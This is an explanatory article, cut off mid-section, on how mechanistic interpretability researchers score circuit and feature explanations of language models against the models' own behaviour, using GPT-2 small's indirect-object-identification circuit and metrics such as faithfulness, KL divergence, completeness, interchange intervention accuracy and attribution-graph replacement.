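# Using a model's own behaviour to evaluate explanations of how it works

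## What takes the place of ground truth when a model's mechanism is unknown?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a trained neural network, usually a language model, produce a given behaviour and by what steps. Their explanations can be wrong. The obvious way to check an explanation is to compare it with the ground truth, meaning the mechanism the model really uses, known independently of the method under test. However, the ground truth is unknown for almost all models trained in the ordinary way.

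Ground truth is missing because of how people build these models. Engineers choose an architecture, data and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers therefore compare their explanations with something else, most often the behaviour of the model they are explaining, which makes the resulting score self-referential.

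### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains this design for beginners. Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to the vector the output of a set of attention heads and the output of a feed-forward network, often called an MLP. Because layers only add, the running total, called the residual stream, works as a shared channel between early and late components.

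Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys computed for that position and every earlier one. Where the query and key match well, the head "attends", meaning it copies a transformed version of the information there into the current position. The feed-forward networks process each position separately. The intermediate numbers these components produce are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every prompt. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

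### Features, circuits and interventions

Some explanations describe what a model's activations represent. A feature is a property of the input that a person can understand and that the activations encode, such as "this text is in French". Single neurons are a poor place to look for features because one neuron may respond both to French and to Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons.

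A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating those directions. It is a small second network that expands an activation vector h into a much longer vector f, in which only a few entries are active at once, and then uses f to rebuild an approximation ĥ of the original. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers hope that each entry of f then stands for one feature. However, the reconstruction loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, run on the reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million entries, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

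Other explanations are claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. The model can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of that graph proposed to produce the behaviour.

Researchers test such proposals by changing an internal signal and observing the output. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on the same sentence about Italy, records the activations, and substitutes one component's activation from that run into the run about France. If the answer moves towards "Rome", that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

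An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. The crudest kind sets the component's output to zero, a value that later layers may never have received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, which can be just as unfamiliar. If a component's activations lie on a circle, for example, their average falls inside the circle, away from any value the component produces. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, so the component does produce that value. To test a whole circuit, researchers let its components compute normally, ablate everything outside it, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's, which they call faithfulness.

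### A running example: Mary, John and the drink

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, this logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

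(Lower accuracy figures exist. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small at roughly 80% on IOI. A stricter rule, under which any token in the vocabulary can beat the right name, would account for the difference, since the model gives that name a probability of only 49% on average.)

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occur twice, and saying the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. Three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and detect the repetition. Four induction heads, which use the output of two previous-token heads, detect it in a different way. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of three name-mover heads so that they attend to Mary instead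 of John and copy her name to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the paper only speculates about why. Eight backup name movers do little until something disables the regular ones.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside this circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. They computed the averages over prompts with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name. They left the feed-forward networks intact, so their claim covers only the attention heads. The model cannot do the task when every feed-forward network after the first is removed.

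The backup heads were a surprise, and they make ablation results harder to interpret. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over their job. An experimenter who relied on that result would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues did not claim that their account was complete. A targeted search found sets of heads that, when removed from both the circuit and the full model, left the two as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference.

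### The right answer and the real mechanism

In most of machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answer to a task, such as the label on a photograph or "Mary" in the sentence above. For an explanation of a model, it means the mechanism that produced the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The two are easy to confuse when the model answers correctly.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases where the model gets the task wrong. One of its indirect object identification (IOI) prompts reads "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". GPT-2 small prefers Courtney, though the correct name is Sara. A circuit that outputs "Sara" here does better than the model on the task, but it fails as an account of GPT-2 small because it leaves out whatever in the model led to "Courtney".

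The published circuit often fails in this way. Zhang and colleagues found that the model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit matched the model's choice on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer whenever it failed to match one of the model's errors. These mismatches have little effect on the circuit's average score because the model's errors make up less than 1% of the prompts. The circuit still recovered 95.6% of the model's performance on a normalised version of the logit difference.

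Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing pieces by searching for attention heads, at particular positions in the sentence, that would bring the errors back when restored. Adding 63 of these head-and-position pairs raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on prompts held out from the search, and lowered agreement on the correct cases by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with matching structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. The added heads partly carried information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the same heads would have read from the word "snack", the circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The object therefore helps determine which name GPT-2 small chooses on these prompts, although it plays no part in the strike-out-the-duplicate procedure.

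A researcher who checked the circuit only against correct answers would have had no reason to look for the object's influence.

Zhang and colleagues treat reproducing a model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, and correct answers are even weaker evidence. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one computes soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

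### Why nobody has the answer key

The weights of GPT-2 small are public, so anyone can trace every multiplication that leads to "Courtney", but that trace is what needs explaining. Ground truth would be a description, in terms a person can follow, of which multiplications matter and what they accomplish, and no one wrote such a description when the model was made.

Researchers cannot infer a model's mechanism from how they would solve the problem themselves. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Humans might use simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Even the terms for describing a mechanism are unsettled, because the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature and no agreement on the units into which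 a network divides. Rai and colleagues say faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no ground truth, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes the same obstacle in explainable AI more widely.

### What researchers use instead

Human judgement is one substitute for ground truth, used mostly to evaluate explanations of features. Raters look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and say whether a single description fits. Rai and colleagues describe one study that asked raters to score their confidence in an interpretation from 0 to 3, and another that counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. Language models now do some of this rating too. But people are good at finding patterns. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study of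 BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same direction in the activations very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Raters can also find plausible descriptions for directions that an experimenter picked arbitrarily. Their judgement measures whether an explanation makes sense to people, and a false explanation can still make sense to them.

A harder test is practical usefulness, since a correct explanation should help someone do something, such as repair a fault or predict a failure. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own circuit. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, as a control,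 the rate was 0.4%. This is decent evidence that duplicate detection matters, but it provides little support for the role of the 26 heads in particular, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit. Sharkey and colleagues would go further and judge usefulness by a fair comparison with rival methods on real tasks, which they say researchers seldom carry out.

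A third approach is to plant a known mechanism in a model and check whether a method finds it. *Pando* (2026), for instance, tests methods on models whose decisions follow a known decision tree.

The remaining option is the model's own behaviour, the reference that researchers use most for circuits. It is always available, requires only computing time, and does not depend on anyone's intuition about how the task should work. It is also the right reference for the hospital sentence, where an explanation should reproduce the model's answer, "Courtney". Sharkey and colleagues reduce validation in general to whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour.

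A hypothesis about a model's mechanism concerns what happens inside the network, but researchers test it against the network's outputs, which a circuit might reproduce by a route the full model does not take. To score a circuit, they must also ablate the rest of the model, which puts the remaining parts under conditions that do not normally occur. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether a high faithfulness score then shows that the circuit has recovered the model's behaviour or only that it works well under the altered conditions. Both problems make it uncertain whether a score measured against the model itself can validate a claim about what happens inside it.

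## How are scores against the model's own behaviour computed?

Every score against the model's own behaviour compares the intact model with a version in which researchers have replaced some part. They may replace everything outside a circuit, one layer's activations, or a single value, which they swap for one from another prompt. The comparison may cover one averaged number or the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so two scores can differ for the same explanation.

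### Faithfulness

Wang and colleagues computed the faithfulness of their IOI circuit from two averages. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference over many IOI prompts. F(C) is the same average after mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit C. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was the 0.46 mentioned earlier.

Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts with three unrelated names. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an ablated head replaced by its average over IOI prompts would still supply the information that some name occurs twice. They also averaged within each sentence template to leave the grammar intact, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a conjunction in another.

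A gap of 0.46 is small for a model that averages 3.56, but it would be large for one that averages 0.6. A ratio solves this problem. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods across several models and tasks, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the "empty circuit", meaning the model with all its components ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the proposed circuit 2.6. Then f = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8, or about 0.86, so the proposed circuit recovers about 86% of the difference between the empty circuit and the full model. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means it matches the full model's average.

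MIB uses resample ablation. Each prompt is paired with a fixed counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and the components outside the circuit take the values they had on the counterfactual. The logit difference is then taken between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the counterfactual. Mueller and colleagues point out that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it contains a random name, the circuit only has to account for why the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, which is easier than accounting for why it prefers Mary to John.

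The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit difference, so a circuit without them may score above 1. The ratio also becomes unstable when the full model barely beats the empty circuit, because the denominator is then close to zero. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be able to do a task before anyone looks for the circuit for that task. In their tests, GPT-2 small got 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions.

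The empty circuit's score depends on the ablation. If a different ablation gave it a score of 1.5 instead of 0.2, and the other two numbers stayed the same, f would drop from 0.86 to 0.73. In practice m(C) would change too, so the choice of ablation can alter the ranking of two circuits.

### How averages hide errors

Both versions of faithfulness average the logit difference over prompts before comparing the circuit with the full model. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit has 5 on the first and 1 on the second. Both average 3, so the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is 0 and f is 1, although the circuit differs from the model by 2 on each prompt. A circuit with 7 and −1 would get the same perfect score, even though it gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one on the second prompt.

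Comparing the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging fixes this. The absolute error is 2 on both prompts, so the mean absolute error is 2 and the mean squared error is 4. For the circuit with 7 and −1, the mean absolute error is 4. Researchers who report only a ratio of averages discard this information, although they had to compute the individual values to get the averages.

Even the average error can hide rare failures. For example, the IOI circuit doesn't reproduce most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. To detect such failures, researchers have to score the rare prompts separately.

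### KL divergence

The logit difference covers two tokens out of roughly 50,000 in GPT-2's vocabulary. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers all of them. The intervention is the same as for faithfulness, but the comparison is between the full model's probabilities, P_M, and the circuit's, P_C:

KL(P_M ‖ P_C) = Σ P_M(t) · log(P_M(t) / P_C(t)),

where the sum runs over every token t. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit.

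Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.03 and "the" 0.37, while the circuit gives them 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. Mary is 20 times as likely as John in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit looks perfect by that measure. But the model's most likely next word is "Mary" and the circuit's is "the". The KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.41.

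Because the divergence is never negative, errors on different prompts cannot cancel. In the example with logit differences of 5 and 1, the divergences would be about 0.05 and 0.17 if the two names were the only possible tokens. The second error is larger because a logit difference of 1 raises the wrong name's probability from 5% in the full model to 27%, while a difference of 5 only lowers it to below 1%.

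KL divergence has drawbacks too. It penalises a circuit for every change in the output, even those unrelated to the behaviour under study. Someone studying how GPT-2 chooses between two names may not care whether the circuit also reproduces the probability of "the". The divergence also depends on direction, since KL(P_M ‖ P_C) and KL(P_C ‖ P_M) generally differ, so a reported number is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which they used.

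### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can match the full model's score and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two routes to the right answer, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 3. A circuit that contains only the first route scores 3, as the model does. Removing the first route from both exposes the omission, because the circuit then scores 0 while the model still scores 3.

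Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a criterion that they call completeness. For any set K of components in the circuit, they remove K from the circuit and from the full model and measure

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where the backslash means "without". A complete circuit keeps this gap small for every choice of K. The backup name movers show why a real model needs such a test. A circuit that left them out would collapse once someone removed the three regular name movers, while the full model would hardly change.

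Nobody can check every K for a circuit of this size, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Researchers have to sample subsets or search for bad ones, so a good completeness result means they found no large gap among the sets they tried. Wang and colleagues did find a large gap, the 3.09 described earlier.

Completeness alone would favour enormous circuits, since the whole model is complete by definition. Minimality guards against padding. It requires that for every component v in the circuit there be some set K, drawn from the rest of the circuit, for which removing v makes a clear difference:

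|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

The set K accounts for redundancy. If a circuit has two complete routes, removing one component of the first route changes nothing, because the second route still works. The component's contribution becomes visible once the second route is removed as part of K. This makes minimality a lenient test, because a component passes if it matters in some damaged version of the circuit, even if it makes no difference in the intact one.

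### CPR and CMD

Most methods for finding circuits give every edge of the model's graph an importance score and keep the edges above a threshold. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit and, usually, higher faithfulness. Comparing two methods at a single threshold may therefore reveal more about the threshold than about the methods. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and compute two areas from the resulting curve. If C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the edges, then

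CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio and is the area under the curve. CMD stands for integrated circuit-model distance and is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. The benchmark approximates both by joining the measured points with straight lines.

Mueller and colleagues introduced two measures because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. CPR, where higher is better, suits researchers who want to find the components that help the model do the task. CMD, where 0 is best, suits those who want to find every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones like the negative name movers. A method that leaves out the harmful components can push f above 1, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD.

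Suppose a method's circuits score 0.8 over half the range of sizes and 1.2 over the other half. Its CPR is 1.0, the same as for a method whose circuits match the model at every size, but its CMD is 0.2. CMD takes the absolute difference at each size, so a shortfall at one size cannot cancel an excess at another. Errors on different prompts can still cancel earlier, when f is computed, so the circuit with logit differences of 5 and 1 would add no error to CMD.

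The areas also give a lot of weight to large circuits. On the scale these formulas use, circuits with at least half of the edges take up half the range, while those with at most a tenth take up a tenth. People have the best chance of understanding small circuits, so the left end of the curve matters as well as the total area when choosing a method for that purpose.

The best achievable value of either area is unknown for an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit, so for that model they could score the edges directly instead.

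### Interchange interventions

A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network matter. Some explanations also specify a procedure with named intermediate results, and causal abstraction is a framework for testing such explanations. Its basic experiment is the interchange intervention, in which the researcher makes the same swap in the procedure and the network and checks whether the two still agree.

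Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two, stores their sum S in a particular group of neurons, and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher takes 1 + 2 + 3 as the main prompt and 4 + 5 + 6 as the donor. Under the claimed procedure, replacing the main prompt's S with the donor's value, 9, gives 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same swap in the network, the researcher runs the donor prompt, copies the activations of those neurons, and inserts them into the run on 1 + 2 + 3, which then continues through the later layers. If the network outputs 12, the claim passes on this pair. The correct answers to the two prompts are 6 and 15, so the network would not output 12 if the swap had no effect or if it copied the donor's answer.

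Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network and the procedure give the same output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as 1 − R, where R is the average disagreement over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of swaps. For example, an experimenter might swap each of a procedure's many intermediate results with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Asiaee describes swapping with probability 0.5 as a much more severe test, so an IIA of 0.95 at one probability is not comparable with 0.95 at the other.

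The measured accuracy is also an estimate from a finite number of tests. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee uses a standard bound in which n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tests give a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ. A margin of 0.02 at 95% confidence takes about 4,600 tests. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. A researcher who stops as soon as the result looks good needs a wider interval.

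MIB uses interchange interventions in its second track, which compares methods for finding where a network stores an intermediate result. Distributed alignment search, which learns the location from labelled examples, did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons.

A related score asks how much of a behaviour one component can restore. The researcher starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, runs the model on the corrupted one, and copies in the component's activations from the clean run. Asiaee defines the normalised recovery as

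Δ = (g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr),

where g is a measure of behaviour such as the logit difference, and then cuts off values below 0 or above 1. If the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 0, the component recovers half of the behaviour. The formula has the same form as faithfulness, but Asiaee computes it for each prompt pair before averaging and cuts off the excess. Patched scores of 5 and 1 would therefore give 1 and 0.67, with an average of 0.83 rather than 1. The cost is that a patch that overshoots to 5 gets the same perfect mark as one that lands exactly on 3.

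### Loss recovered for sparse autoencoders

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. It does not measure how much the error affects later layers, which may be more sensitive to a small error in one direction than to a large error in another.

Loss recovered measures the effect on prediction. The text, the weights and all other layers stay the same, and the researcher replaces one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better. With L_M for the intact model, L_S for the model running on reconstructions and L_0 for the model with that layer's activations ablated,

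loss recovered = (L_0 − L_S) / (L_0 − L_M).

If these losses are 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with the activations set to zero, the autoencoder recovers 4.8 / 5.0 = 96% of the loss. With a milder ablation that raises the loss only to 5.0, the same autoencoder recovers 1.8 / 2.0 = 90%. The reconstruction increases the loss by 0.2 in both cases, and this increase is often easier to interpret than the percentage. The GPT-4 result cited earlier expresses such an increase as an equivalent reduction in computing power.

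This score is only partly based on the model's own behaviour. The model's own loss determines what counts as 100%, but that loss measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote. A reconstruction could make some predictions better and others worse and still recover 100%. A KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction would reflect those changes.

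### Completeness and replacement in attribution graphs

Some explanations trace the steps from prompt to answer through features instead of attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds such explanations from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. These transcoders are "cross-layer", so a feature can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward networks in its own layer and all later ones. The paper calls the model a "replacement model" once transcoders have replaced all its feed-forward networks.

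The simplest score for a replacement model is how often its most likely next token matches the original's. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, the tokens matched 50% of the time. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so that easy tokens would not inflate the result.

A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is hard to use for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add back the exact error that the transcoders make at each layer and position, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, however good or bad the features are, so comparing outputs can't show how good the features are. Two other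 scores measure how much of the match depends on the added errors.

Both scores come from an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits, and the weight of an edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. To score the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it. If A is the matrix of these weights, then A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes.

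*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores. Completeness is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more. This is different from the completeness of a circuit in Wang and colleagues' sense. Replacement is the fraction of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output that run entirely through features.

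A small example shows how completeness and replacement differ. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error term. Completeness is 0.8 because each node gets 80% of its input from known sources. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because it counts only paths that avoid the error terms at both steps. With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.8, but replacement would be about 0.11.

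On one prompt, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the graph from ordinary transcoders, which work one layer at a time. Shorter paths probably account for much of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer graph and 3.7 for the per-layer graph. However, the shorter paths may partly be an artefact. If the original model builds up its answer over several layers, a cross-layer feature that does this in one step improves the score but describes the model less accurately.

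Pruning lowers both scores because Ameisen and colleagues count everything they remove as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the 55-node graph produced by their default setting had a completeness of 0.70.

These scores can also rank autoencoders differently than reconstruction error does. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compares several autoencoder designs on 300 held-out conversations. A "nested" design reconstructed individual tokens slightly worse than the ordinary one (normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162), but it had the best completeness and replacement scores at every conversation length.

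Even a perfect score on both would leave part of the computation unexplained, because the attention patterns are frozen. The graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, and a graph with frozen attention uses the resulting pattern without showing how those heads produced it.

Both scores also describe the local replacement model, which may not respond to changes as the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same perturbations in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

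### What "closure" means

The phrase "observable closure" has no settled definition. A reasonable working definition is how fully an explanation, taken alone, accounts for the model's measured outputs. A local replacement model reproduces the output exactly, but it would not count as closed because it needs its error terms to do so. A circuit with zero KL divergence on every test prompt would come close, although it still relies on average or resampled values from the ablated parts of the model.

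A "closure test", by contrast, removes the proposed circuit and keeps the rest of the model. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, sets a group of heads to zero and measures the change in loss, in accuracy and in the logit of the right token. Xu then does the same with five random groups of equal size and computes

z = (change from the proposed group − mean change from the random groups) / standard deviation of the random groups' changes.

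For a group to pass, removing it must raise the loss and lower the other two measures, at least one z must lie well outside the random range, and at most one of the five random groups may raise the loss as much when removed. A group can pass without being able to produce the behaviour by itself, because the test measures only the effect of removing it.

In the study of dynamical systems, a set of measured quantities is closed if its current values are enough to predict its future values. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) defines an observation P as self-closed if any two states that look the same under P still look the same after one step. In symbols, P(X) = P(X′) implies P(Φ(X)) = P(Φ(X′)), where Φ is the rule that updates the state. A swinging pendulum's position and velocity together are closed, but its position alone is not, since a pendulum at the bottom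 of its arc may be moving left or right. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) makes the same point about a sine wave, which takes one number to describe at any instant but two to predict. It uses "task closure" for the smallest set of coordinates that can answer a given family of questions.

Past measurements can sometimes make up for the missing quantities. *Predictability of Observables of Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves that in linear systems, a finite stretch of an observable's own history is enough to predict it. Transformers are nonlinear, and the paper notes that a finite history is generally not enough in nonlinear systems.

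Physicists apply a similar idea to levels of description. *Emergence* (2025) calls a system informationally closed at the large scale if its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without further facts about the small scale, as when engineers predict the flow of water without tracking molecules. The system is causally closed if it can be controlled at the large scale without such facts. *Software in the natural world* (2024) proves that its formal versions of the two properties are equivalent, though causal closure supports claims about what would happen under changed conditions only if the underlying system is fully observed.

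*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) comes closest to the phrase itself with its "backward closure of observable information" in transformers. This closure starts from a chosen set of observations and keeps adding the distinctions needed to predict them one more training step ahead. It therefore concerns how a model's measured properties develop during training, not whether a circuit accounts for an answer.

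The difference between predicting a target and being closed also matters for circuits. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* points out that an observation can predict one chosen quantity perfectly without being self-closed. Similarly, an explanation might predict a model's logit difference on every prompt but be unable to predict its own intermediate quantities from one layer to the next. A faithfulness score would not reveal this failure, because it depends only on the output.

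Two further uses of closure concern meaning. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes the class of all circuits that share one interpretation and calls it closed under a set of interventions if those interventions never lead outside the class. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, apply closure to a vocabulary. They define a concept as a set of descriptions together with exactly the objects that satisfy them. A translation from the model's terms into a person's terms preserves concepts if it keeps the objects the same, as when "black" becomes "noir". They require translations to preserve concepts because they consider a user's ability to predict a model's output necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

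### The scores side by side

| Score | Reference | Intervention | What a perfect value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | Full model's average logit difference | Ablate everything outside the circuit | 0: the averages are equal, though individual prompts may differ |
| Normalised faithfulness, f | The same average, measured from the empty circuit | Ablate everything outside the circuit | 1: the averages are equal, though individual prompts may differ |
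| KL divergence | Full model's probability for every token | Ablate everything outside the circuit | 0: identical probabilities on every prompt tested |
| Circuit completeness | Full model without the components K | Remove K from both circuit and model | 0 for every K: both respond equally to each removal, on average |
| Minimality | The circuit without K | Remove one more component | No fixed value: each component should matter for some K |
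| CPR | Full model's average logit difference | Ablate everything outside circuits of ten sizes | No maximum: higher means better average task performance |
| CMD | Full model's average logit difference | Ablate everything outside circuits of ten sizes | 0: the averages are equal at every size |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Network's output after a swap | Copy activations from a donor prompt | 1: the procedure predicted the result of every swap tested |
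| Patching recovery | Model's behaviour on the clean prompt | Restore clean activations in a corrupted run | 1: the component restores all of the behaviour, or overshoots |
| Loss recovered | Intact model's loss on the same text | Replace a layer's activations with their reconstruction | 1: equal average loss, possibly from different predictions |
| Graph completeness | All inputs to the graph's nodes | None at scoring; transcoders and error terms already stand in for the feed-forward networks | 1: no influential node gets input from an error term |
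| Graph replacement | All paths to the output | None at scoring, as above | 1: no path to the output starts from an error term |
| Closure test | Damage from removing random groups of equal size | Set the proposed heads to zero | No fixed value: the damage should far exceed the random range |

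## What can agreement with the model's own behaviour establish?

Comparing an explanation with the model's behaviour is a better way to refute it than to confirm it. If a circuit can't reproduce the behaviour it supposedly causes, either the circuit or the test is flawed. A circuit that does reproduce the behaviour may be right, but so may any other explanation that predicts the same outputs.

### Why the model is a convenient reference

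Researchers can record the model's behaviour on any prompt they can write. To study how a circuit handles misspelt names, a researcher only has to run the full model on such prompts and record what it does. This usually takes little compute. Xu's closure test, for example, requires seven runs of the model on each of 2,000 prompts and no training.

Checking an explanation against the model's own behaviour also doesn't require anyone to label the right explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people could not supply such labels, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The paper uses "faithfulness" broadly, to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

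Plausible explanations can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who trusted only the answers with highlighted words would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also say that faithfulness tests should not use correct answers supplied by people, because an explanation should cover the model's mistakes too. KL divergence meets this condition, but the logit difference only partly meets it, since a person chooses which two tokens to compare.

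A model's mistakes can be useful evidence because some explanations predict them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) points out that a model may rely on a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer. If an explanation identifies that rule correctly, the model should make mistakes on the inputs where the rule fails.

### How behaviour can refute an explanation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that researchers can reliably correct a claim about a model only if some result could show that it is false. Causal scrubbing is a procedure for finding such results. The researcher writes down which components matter, what each one computes and where its information comes from. If this explanation is correct, certain swaps should make no difference to the output.

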